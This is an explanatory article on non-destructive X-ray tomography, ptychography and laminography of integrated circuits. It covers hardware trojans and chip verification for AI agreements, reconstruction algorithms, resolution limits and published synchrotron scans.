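# Non-destructive X-ray tomography and ptychography of integrated circuits

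## What is inside a chip, and why look at it with X-rays?

X-ray tomography and X-ray ptychography can produce a three-dimensional picture of the wiring inside an integrated circuit without taking the circuit apart. Tomography combines views from many angles into one volume, as a hospital CT scanner does. Ptychography computes a very sharp image from the patterns that a narrow X-ray beam makes on a detector after passing through the sample. Engineers want these pictures to find faults and to check that a factory made what the designer ordered. Researchers who work on international agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) also have reason to want them, because some of their proposals depend on chips that rival states would all have to trust.

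### The layers of a die

An integrated circuit sits on a die, a piece of silicon that may be a few millimetres or a few centimetres across. The transistors, the switches that do the computing, lie at the surface of the silicon. A voltage on a transistor's gate turns the current between two other parts of the transistor on or off. In most processors of the past decade, that current runs through a thin upright fin of silicon with the gate wrapped over it. Designers usually build circuits from standard cells, which are ready-made groups of transistors that each carry out one logical operation.

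The interconnect sits above the transistors and wires them together. It is a stack of metal layers joined by short vertical connections called vias. Levi and Aeppli (2022) write in *The Naked Chip* that a modern processor has more than 15 of these layers, and they compare the view from above to a city's street grid. The wires are finest in the lowest layers and become wider and sparser toward the top, where contact pads connect the die to its package.

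How large the range is can be seen in the figures for Intel's 10 nm process in WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018*. They give the pitch of each layer, which is the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next:

| Metal layer | Pitch |
|---|---|
| M0 | 40 nm |
| M1 | 36 nm |
| M2 to M4 | 44 nm |
| M5 | 52 nm |
| M6 | 84 nm |
| M7 and M8 | 112 nm |
| M9 and M10 | 160 nm |
| TM0 | 1,080 nm |
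| TM1 | 11,000 nm (11 µm) |

The pitch grows about three-hundredfold from M1 to the top layer, and tracing a signal from one transistor to a contact pad means following it across that whole range of sizes. Later processes have more layers. Intel 4 has 18, according to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology*. A diagram in slides by Intel's Ann Kelleher (2021) labels sixteen layers from M0 to M15 and two thicker ones above them, and shows wiring on both the front and back of the silicon.

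### From process node to package

Manufacturers name each generation of their technology, or process node, with a length such as 22 nm, 7 nm or 2 nm. This number once matched the length of the gate and half the pitch of the metal wires, which were roughly equal and shrank together, but it stopped matching them long ago. 3D InCites' *IFTLE 462 If Not a Node Then What* (2020) describes devices at the 22 nm node with gates 26 nm long, a metal half-pitch of 40 nm and fins 8 nm wide, so nothing on the die measured 22 nm. According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, "2 nm" from three manufacturers can also mean three different sets of dimensions.

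*The Node Is Nonsense*, an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, reports a proposal by Paolo Gargini, chairman of an industry roadmap group, to replace the node name with three numbers: the spacing of the gates, the spacing of the metal wires and the number of tiers of devices. These are the numbers that matter for imaging. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, a newsletter on the plans of the Belgian research institute imec, gives a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 22 nm at the 2 nm node. A wire takes up about half the pitch, so the narrowest lines on a "2 nm" chip should be around 11 nm wide, several times larger than the name suggests.

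Engineers start designing a chip by describing its behaviour in a language similar to a programming language. Software turns this description into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. Other software then places the components and wires and produces a layout file, usually in GDSII format, which gives the shapes to be made in each layer. A microscope image corresponds to the layout, so an analyst who wants to know what the circuit does has to work backwards from the image to the netlist.

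Several firms usually share this work. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes how a design passes between them. The design's owner may give the netlist to an outside design house, which makes the layout. The layout then goes to a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips for other companies. The foundry uses it to make masks, which are the stencils for printing the chip's layers. The finished dies go to other plants for assembly and packaging. Anyone who receives the files or silicon along the way could return something slightly different.

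### Hardware trojans

A malicious change of this sort, made during design or manufacture, is called a hardware trojan. Its payload may be a kill switch or an information leak, two examples from the slides for *Red Team vs. Blue Team* by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. One of the simplest trojans they describe swaps one standard cell for another, a NAND for a NOR. A NAND cell outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1, and a NOR cell outputs 1 only when both are 0, so the two cells give different outputs exactly when their inputs differ. If an attacker makes the swap where the inputs almost always match, the chip works normally until they differ, and then one signal has the wrong value. If that signal controls whether a region of memory is locked, the wrong value unlocks it.

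NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of trojans mostly in the first stages of a chip's design and manufacture. EEJournal reports that researchers at Tallinn University of Technology showed that an attacker could insert a trojan into a chip's mask set. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes the most versatile threat as the addition of malicious logic to the layout at the fabrication stage, after the designer has handed over the files.

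Testing finds ordinary defects in a chip well, but a competent attacker will choose a trojan trigger that no ordinary test produces. Suppose the trojan activates only when one particular 64-bit value appears on a data path. There are about 18 billion billion such values, and a buyer who tried a billion of them every second would need more than 580 years to try them all. A trigger that depends on a sequence of values is even harder to find. Other tests compare a chip's power use or other emissions with those of a "golden" chip, one that is known to be clean, but the buyer of a commercial chip generally has neither a golden chip nor the design files. *COVERT* (2026) offers a partial solution for this case, using knowledge of existing processor designs to provoke rare internal events that an attacker would be likely to choose as a trigger. This improves the odds of activating a trojan, but a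 chip that passes may still contain one with a trigger that the testers did not think of. Building a detector into the chip does not help much, because a malicious manufacturer can alter the detector too, as *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes.

### Chips that would verify an agreement

The same difficulty is greater for verification chips, which would measure or report on the use of AI hardware so that the parties to an agreement can check one another's compliance. An agreement might require, for example, that a very large AI model pass certain safety tests before wide release. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), whether such agreements are politically feasible can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working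 paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes AI chips with built-in security features that would log traces of their own activity for later, confidential analysis. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor", sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, which would produce trustworthy statements about how the AI chip has been used and could optionally enforce rules on it. These are still plans, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that on-chip metering of computation and enforcement in hardware do not yet exist at the grade a treaty would need.

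A state has reason to distrust a verification chip made by a rival or a rival's supplier. The chip could falsely report compliance in the rival's data centres, or leak secrets or disable machines in the state's own. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall the speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they warn that one bloc might exploit a planted flaw to restrict the other bloc's chips. Baker and colleagues observe that if the designer is suspect as well as the factory, someone has to check the design for backdoors and also check that the silicon matches it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid the problem by specifying a device that records fingerprints of all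 data entering and leaving a data centre, without requiring both sides to trust any single processor. They justify this with a survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, which found that no single technique protects sufficiently against tampering in manufacture. If such designs succeed, fewer chips will need inspection. The device does not prevent hidden computation inside the data centre, but it is meant to stop the results from getting out.

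### Taking a chip apart

Proposals that rely on a trusted chip generally include looking inside some chips. Aarne and Petrie ask for detailed physical imaging of a small random sample of finished devices, and Baker and colleagues list delayering, scanning and verifying the circuit.

Delayering is the established method. A technician opens the package, exposes the die and polishes or etches away one layer at a time. After each step, the technician images the new surface with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a focused beam of electrons across it. The SEM shows only what is at or near the surface, so each layer has to be removed to see the one below. Software stitches the images together, and the analyst compares them with images of a golden chip or with the layout file. Some layers take much more work than others. *Two Countermeasures* cites an estimate that good images of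 the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the first metal layer, cost 16 times as much as those of a metal layer. Machines can do part of the job unattended. The University of Florida's *Lecture 10 IC Reverse Engineering* (2021) describes an automated workflow that went through 25, 50 and 40 layers in three areas of a smartcard chip.

Puschner and colleagues tested how well the comparison catches trojans on four chips, made at the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm nodes and containing about 3.4 million standard cells in total. Because the chips had already been made, a "red team" made ten small changes per chip in the design files instead, which creates the same mismatch, as All About Circuits explains. A "blue team" that did not know what to look for or where then removed the silicon from the back of each chip by milling and etching, imaged the lowest layer and compared it with the files. It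 found all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replaced ones. All three misses and 360 of the 517 false alarms were on the 28 nm chip, which has the smallest features. Imaging took between 23 and 53 hours per chip for areas of one to two square millimetres.

This is strong evidence that delayering can detect trojans that change cells on older nodes. But the blue team looked only at the lowest layer, so they would have missed a rerouted wire further up. Wiring on the back of a chip, as in Kelleher's diagram, would also obstruct the approach from behind.

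The larger drawback is that delayering removes the chip's wiring or silicon, so the chip cannot be used afterwards. No chip running in a data centre can therefore have been inspected this way. Attempts to make delayering faster can destroy even more chips. Baker and colleagues suggest taking as many copies of a chip as it has layers, grinding each copy down to a different depth and scanning them all at once, but they acknowledge that this requires more equipment and more chips.

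### What X-rays offer

X-rays pass through material that would stop the electrons of an SEM. Levi and Aeppli used a beam from the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron (a ring-shaped accelerator that produces very intense X-rays). The beam penetrates about 30 µm into a chip, which is enough to cross the metal layers from top to bottom but far too little to cross a 10 mm wide chip from edge to edge. This limit affects how a whole chip must be positioned in the beam.

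A scan produces a volume that an analyst can slice along any plane, and it leaves the chip's layers in place. Delayering also produces a set of images, but if one is blurred or shows a speck of dust over a cell, it can't be retaken because the layer no longer exists. Dust and debris accounted for 161 of the false alarms that Puschner and colleagues recorded. With an intact chip, the inspector can rescan the doubtful spot, or a second party can scan it independently.

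Levi, who helped invent the method, imagines that it could one day be part of a process for certifying chips that businesses and governments use, according to USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019). People outside the project have been more reserved. Puschner and colleagues judged that X-ray scanning seems more promising than delayering but is "still at an early stage", as quoted in a forum thread, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*.

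Laboratories that study chip failures regularly inspect packaged chips with X-rays. Much like a medical scan, this records how strongly each part of the object absorbs the beam. In *Absorption and Phase-Contrast Microtomography Using Direct X-Ray Detection*, Corzi, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) scanned a small amplifier chip in its plastic package from 300 angles in a little over four hours. The images show the metal terminals and the gold wires, about 18 µm thick, that connect them to the die. Their resolution was about 21 µm, nearly 600 times the finest metal pitch in Intel's 10 nm process, so a similar scan of a chip made in that process would show none of its interconnect. The University of Florida lecture includes a sharper three-dimensional X-ray image, with a resolution of 0.7 µm. That might be enough to separate the topmost wires in the Intel stack, but little beneath them.

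Inspection at this level can still catch a crude attack, such as the addition of a whole second chip to a chip card, an example from the same lecture. But if an attacker replaced the die with one that had the same size and contacts and different internal wiring, the two packages would look alike. Telling them apart takes a resolution of tens of nanometres or better, which is why Levi, Aeppli and their colleagues turned to ptychography.

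## How do X-rays produce a three-dimensional picture of a chip?

A light microscope forms its image with a lens, but lenses work less well for X-rays, which interact so weakly with matter that a lens barely bends them. An X-ray lens gathers rays from only a narrow range of angles, and it often limits how sharp an X-ray microscope can be, according to the Paul Scherrer Institut's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming*. To avoid this limit, the institute, which runs the Swiss Light Source, has spent years developing ptychography, in which a computer replaces the image-forming lens.

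### From diffraction patterns to an image

Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe (2021), in *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy for Imaging of Integrated Circuits*, describe an early two-dimensional experiment on a chip made at the 110 nm node. The X-rays had an energy of 6.2 keV, or a wavelength of 0.2 nm. A lens in front of the chip served only to shape the beam. The chip sat beyond the focus, where the beam had widened again to 10 µm, and a detector 7.2 m further on recorded the pattern of scattered X-rays. A stage then moved the chip by about 3.5 µm, and the detector recorded the next pattern. After 70 minutes the team had almost 12,000 patterns from an area of 500 by 290 µm.

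The beam has to be coherent, meaning that its waves keep a fixed relation to one another across the whole spot, as they do in a laser pointer. Waves scattered by different parts of the chip then interfere and leave a stable pattern of bright and dark patches on the detector. Only the coherent part of an X-ray beam is useful for this, so the important measure of a source is its coherent flux, the number of photons per second that can interfere in this way.

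Levi and Aeppli use the example of a slit and two points to explain why such patterns reveal where things are. Two points in a wide beam produce an interference pattern that depends on the distance between them. If both points move sideways together, the pattern stays the same, so it doesn't show where they are. A slit on its own produces a different pattern. When the points sit inside the slit, the two patterns combine, and the combination changes as the points move, so the slit's edge serves as a reference for their position. In ptychography, the edge and uneven brightness of the beam provide that reference, and a chip is in effect a very large number of points.

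A wave has an amplitude, the height of its crests, and a phase, its place in the cycle at a given moment. A detector counts photons, which gives the square of the amplitude but not the phase. If both were known, a single calculation would turn the pattern back into the wave that left the chip, but without the phase, many different objects fit the same pattern. Physicists call this the phase problem, and *Computational microscopy with coherent diffractive imaging and ptychography* (Miao, 2025) describes the repeated calculation that solves it.

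The two unknowns in the calculation are the beam P (often called the probe) and the object O, which describes how the chip changes the wave at each point r. The calculation starts with a rough guess at the beam and usually a blank object. One pass of the loop for a spot at position s runs as follows.

1. Multiply the beam by the object to get the exit wave, the wave just behind the chip: ψ(r) = P(r − s) · O(r).
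2. Propagate the exit wave to the detector. Over a distance of several metres this amounts to a Fourier transform: Ψ(q) = F(ψ), where q is a position on the detector.
3. Keep the calculated phase, but replace the calculated amplitude with the measured one, the square root of the recorded intensity I(q): Ψ′(q) = √I(q) · Ψ(q) / |Ψ(q)|.
4. Transform back to get a corrected exit wave: ψ′(r) = F⁻¹(Ψ′).
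5. Use the difference between the corrected and the old exit wave to update the object: O′(r) = O(r) + conj(P(r − s)) · (ψ′(r) − ψ(r)) / max|P|². Then update the beam in the same way, with the roles of P and O exchanged.

In the last step, "conj" stands for the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the phase. Multiplying by it removes the beam's phase from the correction and makes the correction largest where the beam is brightest and the data are therefore most informative. This form of the object update is used in ePIE, which *A Deep Generative Approach to Oversampling in Ptychography* (2022) describes as one of the most widely used algorithms for the task.

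The program then moves to the next spot, starting with the updated object and beam. One iteration covers all the spots. Miao says that tens or hundreds of iterations are normally enough, but *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used 1,000 for every viewing angle to image a 16 nm chip.

### Why the spots must overlap

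If the spots did not overlap, each pattern would have to be solved separately, with too few measurements. Each point on the chip has two unknowns, amplitude and phase, but a detector pixel supplies only one number. In the experiment on the 110 nm chip, each pattern accounted for about 12 µm² of new area while the spot covered about 78 µm², so the beam lit each point roughly six times. That overlap gives about six measurements for every two unknowns, a ratio of three. Sampling the patterns more finely on the detector raises the ratio further. In principle a ratio of 1 can be enough, but Miao notes that with real, noisy data it has to be several times larger.

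If the program calculates the wrong phases for one pattern, the resulting image of that piece of the chip will disagree with the image from the neighbouring pattern, because the two pieces share most of their area. The correct phases must therefore give a single object that fits all the patterns.

The required overlap is judged from experience. *Ptychography* (Guizar-Sicairos and Thibault, 2021) gives the rule that the beam should light every region at least twice. *A Message-Passing Perspective on Ptychographic Phase Retrieval* (2025) cites a stricter rule, an overlap of more than 60%. The 110 nm experiment just met this, with steps of 3.5 µm and a spot of 10 µm. The 2025 paper also compared several algorithms at overlaps of 60, 50 and 40%. ePIE remained stable throughout but never fitted the data down to the level of the noise. rPIE, a faster variant, did better when the overlap was sufficient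 but became unstable at 40%.

The spots can still be much further apart than the details in the finished picture. Iterative algorithms, which Faulkner and Rodenburg brought to ptychography in 2004, made this possible. According to Guizar-Sicairos and Thibault, the earlier mathematics needed steps as small as the resolution. The image of the 110 nm chip had a resolution of 40 nm, and steps that small would have required about 90 million patterns instead of 12,000 to cover the same area.

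The surplus data also let the program recover the shape of the beam along with the chip and, within limits, correct errors in the recorded positions of the spots. An imperfect beam does no harm as long as it stays the same during the scan. A somewhat irregular beam is even better, because a perfectly smooth and even one would give the program no features to use as reference points. The program must start with a reasonable estimate of the beam's width and curvature, or it may never converge.

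### Phase contrast and absorption

Ordinary X-ray images show only absorption, and a chip's wiring is so thin that it absorbs very little of the beam. According to standard tables of X-ray constants, 100 nm of copper absorbs about 1% of a 6.2 keV beam. It also shifts the phase of the wave by about a fiftieth of a cycle, which changes the wave more than twenty times as much as the loss of amplitude does. Ptychography recovers the phase, so it can use this stronger signal.

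The size of the phase shift depends on how many electrons the wave meets, so a volume built from phase images maps electron density. *First ptychographic X-ray computed tomography experiment on the NanoMAX beamline* presents its results as such a map. Copper stands out clearly because its electron density is far higher than that of the glass-like insulator around it. The same data also provide an absorption image. In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) list copper, aluminium, tungsten and silicides (compounds of silicon with a metal) among the materials in 16 nm-generation chips that X-ray images can help to tell apart.

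### What limits the sharpness

The resolution depends first on the range of scattering angles the detector captures, not on the width of the beam or the size of the steps. Fine details scatter X-rays further from the straight path than coarse ones do, so a detector that captures only small angles records only coarse structure. The smallest pixel size in the computed image equals the wavelength times the distance to the detector, divided by the detector's width. Levi and Aeppli worked with a wavelength of 0.21 nm, a distance of about 7 m and a target of 13 nm, which together require a detector about 11 cm wide. The X-rays that reach its edge have turned by less than half a degree.

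A wider detector sharpens the picture only if enough photons reach its edge. Very few X-rays scatter that far, so a sharper picture needs many more photons. *Chip Scan* predicts that 10,000 times more coherent flux would improve the resolution from 19 nm to 2 nm in the same measuring time. This fits a fourth-power law, in which making the picture twice as sharp takes about sixteen times as many photons.

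The instrument must also be stable. If the chip drifts by 10 nm during a scan, details of that size blur, as a photograph does when the camera moves. Instruments at the Paul Scherrer Institut use laser beams to measure the position of the sample relative to the lens, and correct it continuously. Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues (2020) report in *LamNI* that the position wavered by about 1 nm during an exposure in the instrument they built for flat samples. When they checked the positions against the X-ray data, they found errors of a little over 4 nm per spot. The beam can also be unsteady. Burst ptychography counters this by splitting each exposure into several short ones.

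All resolutions from this group are half-period values. For a grating with lines and gaps of equal width, the half-period resolution is the width of one line in the finest grating whose lines are still distinct in the image. The comparable measure for a chip is half the pitch of its wires. The finest layer in Intel's 10 nm process has a pitch of 36 nm, so its half-pitch is 18 nm.

### Many angles make a volume

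The picture of the 110 nm chip showed all the layers on top of one another, like every floor plan of a building printed on a single sheet. Tomography separates the layers by adding views from other directions. The operators turn the sample about an axis at right angles to the beam and make a complete ptychographic image, called a projection, at each angle.

Software then lines up the projections and combines them, usually by filtered back-projection. This method sharpens each projection, then spreads it back through an empty volume along the direction in which the X-rays travelled. The sharpening compensates for the blur that the spreading causes. The projections from many directions reinforce one another where the chip contains material.

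The way each projection samples the volume determines how many projections are needed and explains the method's weaknesses. Any volume can be described as a sum of ripples, each with its own direction and spacing, much as a chord is a sum of tones. Widely spaced ripples describe broad shapes, and closely spaced ones describe fine details. A projection adds up everything along the beam, so ripples that rise and fall along the beam cancel out, leaving only those that vary purely at right angles to it. Each projection therefore measures one flat slice through the space of all ripples (Fourier space), and rotating the sample changes the angle of that slice.

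If the sample turns too far between projections, gaps open between the slices, first among the finest ripples, which lie furthest from the centre. The Crowther criterion gives the number of projections needed to close these gaps. A pillar of diameter D imaged at a half-period resolution r needs about πD/(2r) projections over half a turn, so a pillar 10 µm wide needs about 1,050 for a resolution of 15 nm. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues took 914 projections of a pillar of that width in *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*.

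A pillar is the ideal shape for this because the beam passes through about the same amount of material from every side. But a technician has to cut the pillar out of the die, so pillars don't suit a chip that someone wants to keep.

### Tilting the axis

Suppose instead that the operators leave the chip flat and turn it in the beam like a door on its hinges. The X-rays travel a distance t through a slab of thickness t when it faces the beam, and t/cos α when it is turned by an angle α. For a slab 20 µm thick, that distance is 115 µm at 80 degrees. Levi and Aeppli give the beam's penetration as 30 µm, which is close to the distance over which silicon reduces the beam to 37% of its strength. At 80 degrees, then, only about 2% of the photons would get through. Steep angles can't be measured, so a wedge of Fourier space stays empty.

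Laminography avoids the steep angles by tilting the axis. The chip lies flat on a turntable, and the turntable leans so that its axis makes an angle of 61 degrees with the beam, compared with 90 degrees in tomography. As the turntable rotates, the beam enters the chip from a different side each time but always at the same slant. The cosine of 61 degrees is about 0.485, so the path through a 20 µm slab is

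20 µm / 0.485 ≈ 41 µm

at every position of the turntable. About a quarter of the photons get through, and all the projections are of similar quality. The slab in this example is a real one. For their 2019 scan, Holler and colleagues polished the silicon on the back of a 16 nm chip until 20 µm remained, and left the chip otherwise whole, at 2.5 mm on a side.

In tomography the view from behind is a mirror image of the view from the front, so half a turn is enough. With a tilted axis opposite views differ, and the chip has to make a full turn. The number of projections then depends on the thickness of the patterned layers, and a wider chip only needs more spots at each angle. The reasoning behind the Crowther criterion gives about (πT/r) · tan 61° projections for a thickness T and a resolution r. For the high-resolution volume from 2019, which was 7.8 µm deep and had a resolution of 18.9 nm,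 that is about 2,300 projections. The team took 2,872, with 485 diffraction patterns each, or about 1.4 million patterns in all, for a circle of chip 40 µm across.

The turntable of the *LamNI* instrument floats on air while it turns, then settles onto its base for the scan, when it is effectively a clamped metal plate. The mirrors for the laser measurement must keep facing the lasers, so they sit on a second, smaller turntable that rotates the opposite way. After each turn, the mirrors can be off by about a micrometre relative to the chip, far more than the resolution. Software removes this error afterwards by aligning the projections with one another.

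### The missing cone

Tilting the axis leaves some ripples unmeasured. Each projection measures only ripples at right angles to the beam. Since the beam always makes an angle of 61 degrees with the axis, every measured ripple is at least 29 degrees from the axis. The unmeasured ripples fill a double cone around the axis that contains about an eighth of all directions.

*Theory of dichroic X-ray tomography and laminography* (2021) illustrates the loss with a sample of perfectly even sheets stacked along the axis. Every projection of this sample is the same uniform grey, so nobody could work out the order or thickness of the sheets from the projections. A chip has more detail within its layers, but they are also flat and stacked along the axis. In the reconstructed volume, the missing cone stretches features vertically and mixes neighbouring layers, as *Advanced Brain Tissue Imaging with Data-Consistent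 Diffusion Priors in Laminographic X-Ray Nanoimaging* (2026) describes for laminography in general.

The missing data affect some parts of a chip more than others. A via is narrow, so most of the ripples that make it up run sideways and lie outside the cone. Wide sheets of metal, such as those that distribute power, vary mainly in the vertical direction, so they should be affected most.

Nikitin, Wildenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Laminography as a tool for imaging large-size samples with high resolution*, simulated the effect on an artificial chip. Bright metal features had tails that extended into the even regions around them. The tails were clearest at tilts of 40 and 50 degrees from the tomography position, and the researchers recommend staying at 30 or below. The instrument in Switzerland is just within that limit, because its 61-degree geometry corresponds to a tilt of 29 degrees.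 An axis at 70 degrees to the beam would halve the cone, but it would also lengthen the path through a 20 µm slab to 58 µm and lose nearly half of the photons that now get through.

Software cannot fill the cone from the measurements alone, but it can add knowledge from other sources. *Theory of dichroic X-ray tomography and laminography* shows that the gap is in the data, so a more sophisticated reconstruction method cannot recover anything in the cone that filtered back-projection missed. Holler and colleagues therefore drew on the knowledge that a chip consists of a few known materials, and they favoured volumes made of uniform blocks with sharp borders, a technique called total variation minimisation. This improved the picture considerably, but they report that the vertical resolution was still worse than the horizontal. Neural networks that have learned what a typical sample looks like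 are a more recent way to supply the same kind of knowledge.

Using prior knowledge in this way is reasonable for ordinary fault-finding, but whether it is safe in a search for hardware trojans depends on the knowledge used. It is safe to assume that copper has its usual density, even in a hostile chip. *Chip Scan* also suggests using the design files to reduce the number of projections needed. But an inspection checks the chip against those same files, so software that fills gaps with the expected layout could hide the difference the inspector is looking for.

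### Depth of field

The first step of the reconstruction loop multiplies the beam by the object, as if the chip were flat. In a real chip, the wave spreads as it travels through the layers, and the upper layers alter it before it reaches the lower ones. *Resolving 500 nm axial separation by multi-slice X-ray ptychography* explains that simple multiplication works only for samples thinner than the depth of field, the depth over which this spreading is negligible.

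The formula in *X-ray near-field multi-slice ptychography for in-situ imaging* is

depth of field = c · (resolution)² / wavelength

where different researchers put the constant c anywhere from 1.0 to 5.2. At a resolution of 4 nm and a wavelength of 0.2 nm, the square of the resolution divided by the wavelength is 16/0.2, or 80 nm. With the range of c, the depth of field is between 80 and about 420 nm. The metal stack of a processor is several micrometres thick.

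Depth of field is proportional to the square of the resolution, so a picture that is ten times sharper has a depth of field a hundred times smaller. For 15 keV X-rays, *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* gives a depth of field of 6.5 cm at a resolution of 1 µm, 650 µm at 100 nm and 6.5 µm at 10 nm. Laboratory scanners never come near this limit. According to *Chip Scan*, depth of field would have limited the 2019 scan to a resolution of 12 nm, but the scan reached only 19 nm, so the team could still ignore the problem.

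Better models of the wave can extend the depth of field. Multislice ptychography treats the chip as a series of thin slices, multiplying the wave by each slice's effect and letting it spread in between. This is more accurate but takes more computing. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, instead changed the step that combines the projections. Ordinary back-projection spreads each image along straight lines. Their method, taken from optical tomography, accounts for how the wave bends and spreads. It extended the depth of field at least tenfold, even for chips, which scatter strongly. At 4 nm resolution, a tenfold extension gives a depth of field somewhere between 0.8 and 4 µm. That suits a small pillar better than a complete metal stack imaged at a slant of 61 degrees, where the path is twice the thickness.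 Imaging an intact modern processor at 4 nm would probably need a larger extension.

### What a resolution figure means

Nobody has a perfect picture of the inside of a chip to compare a scan with, so researchers test a scan against itself. The standard test is Fourier shell correlation. *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researchers divide the projections into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones and reconstruct a separate volume from each half. They then break both volumes down into ripples and compare them, one spacing at a time:

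FSC(k) = |Σ A · conj(B)| / √(Σ|A|² · Σ|B|²)

A and B are the strengths and phases of the same ripple in the two volumes, and the sums run over all ripples with the same spacing 1/k, whatever their direction. Those ripples form a spherical shell in Fourier space, hence the name. The result is 1 if the two volumes agree perfectly and close to 0 if they share no structure. It normally falls as the ripples get finer, and the resolution is the spacing at which it drops below a chosen threshold. A common choice is the half-bit curve, which marks where the data still carry a small, fixed amount of information.

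The test measures whether the scan is repeatable, so it can miss errors that affect both halves of the data equally. If the operators have the tilt of the axis slightly wrong, both halves contain the same distortion, and the test doesn't detect it. It also doesn't detect errors caused by the missing cone or by any assumption the software uses to fill it. If a program adds the same expected wire to both volumes, the correlation goes up.

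The resolution estimate is also a single number for the whole volume. Since each shell mixes all directions, good horizontal resolution can hide poor vertical resolution, which is the less certain of the two in laminography. Quality also varies across the volume. In the 2019 scan, contrast faded toward the edge of the reconstructed circle, where fewer projections overlapped.

Some teams therefore add a cruder check called a line profile, which measures the distance over which brightness changes across a sharp edge in the finished image. The two methods can disagree. In *X-ray nanotomography reveals formation of single diamonds by block copolymer self-assembly* (2023), Fourier shell correlation gave a resolution of about 7 nm for a polymer-based nanostructure, while line profiles gave about 11 nm from the same data. On a chip whose narrowest wires and gaps are around 11 nm wide, neighbouring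 wires would appear clearly separate at a resolution of 7 nm but barely separate at 11 nm.

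## What resolution has been reached on real chips?

The sharpest published three-dimensional image of a commercial chip has a resolution of 4 nm. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institut made it in 2024 from a tiny piece of a chip at the 7 nm node. The best resolution for an intact chip is 18.9 nm, which the same group reached in 2019 at the 16 nm node. The 2019 figure is more relevant for verification chips that must stay whole.

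These are the main scans so far, all made at synchrotrons:

| Year | Chip | Part scanned | Resolution | Measuring time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Detector chip, 110 nm node | 500 × 290 µm, one flat view | 40 nm | 70 minutes |
| 2017 | Detector chip, 110 nm node | Pillar 10 µm across | 35 nm | – |
| 2017 | Intel Pentium G3260, 22 nm node | Pillar about 10 µm across | 14.6 nm | About a day |
| 2019 | Logic chip, 16 nm node | 300 × 300 µm | 500 nm | About 29 hours |
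| 2019 | The same logic chip | Circle 40 µm across | 18.9 nm | About 53 hours |
| 2024 | Commercial chip, 7 nm node | Roughly 130 µm³ | 4 nm | About 40 hours |
| 2026 | Microcontroller, 40 nm node | About 42 × 42 × 6 µm | About 23 nm at selected edges | – |

The 2019 times and the 2024 volume are estimates from published scan settings and imaging rates.

### From flat pictures to pillars

The 2014 scan described earlier was two-dimensional. Three-dimensional imaging was harder because the sample had to rotate without drifting. The institute's first ptychographic tomography, in 2010, had a resolution of only about 150 nm, no better than that of microscopes with X-ray lenses, because it was limited by how steady and accurate the scanning was.

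After several years of work on stages and laser position measurement, the resolution was ten times better. Holler (2017), in *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, reports 14.6 nm in all directions. The team used an ion beam to cut a pillar about 10 µm across from each of two chips, a detector chip that the institute had designed itself and an Intel processor from a shop. They chose the spot on the Intel processor at random.

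*Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution* (Robinson, 2017) reports a perfect match between the image of the detector chip and its design. The researchers had no design for the Intel chip, so after the X-ray scans they sliced samples of both chips with an ion beam and imaged the slices in an electron microscope. The two sets of images agreed well, though the electron images were poorer. These checks are more informative than a resolution figure alone, because Fourier shell correlation only compares a scan with itself.

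The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3-D X-ray imaging makes the finest details of a computer chip visible* reports that the scan of the Intel chip showed copper wires 45 nm wide and transistors 34 nm high. The 34 nm is probably the height of the fins. Fins at this node are about 8 nm wide, so a scan with 14.6 nm resolution could locate a transistor but not measure the width of its fin. In the detector chip, the team also noticed that the gate contacts varied in thickness and that some seemed not to be fully connected.

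The scans were slow. A single view of an area 5 µm square took just under a minute, according to Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution*, and a volume needs hundreds of views.

### A whole chip in the beam

Besides damaging the chip, cutting a pillar means the team has to decide where to look first and can't move to a neighbouring spot afterwards. Holler and Guizar-Sicairos write in *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging* that the group spent about 15 months building its laminography instrument to avoid this limitation.

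The first test used a full-sized logic chip made at the 16 nm node, with a small platinum cross deposited on its surface to mark the region of interest. The cross wasn't visible in any of the first X-ray views, but it appeared a few days later in a slice through the finished volume. A feature too faint to notice in a single view can therefore still show up once the software has combined thousands of views.

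The fine scan separated all the chip's layers, down to the lowest. The tightest wires at the 16 nm node have a pitch of about 64 nm, or a half-pitch of 32 nm, so the resolution of 18.9 nm was somewhat finer than needed.

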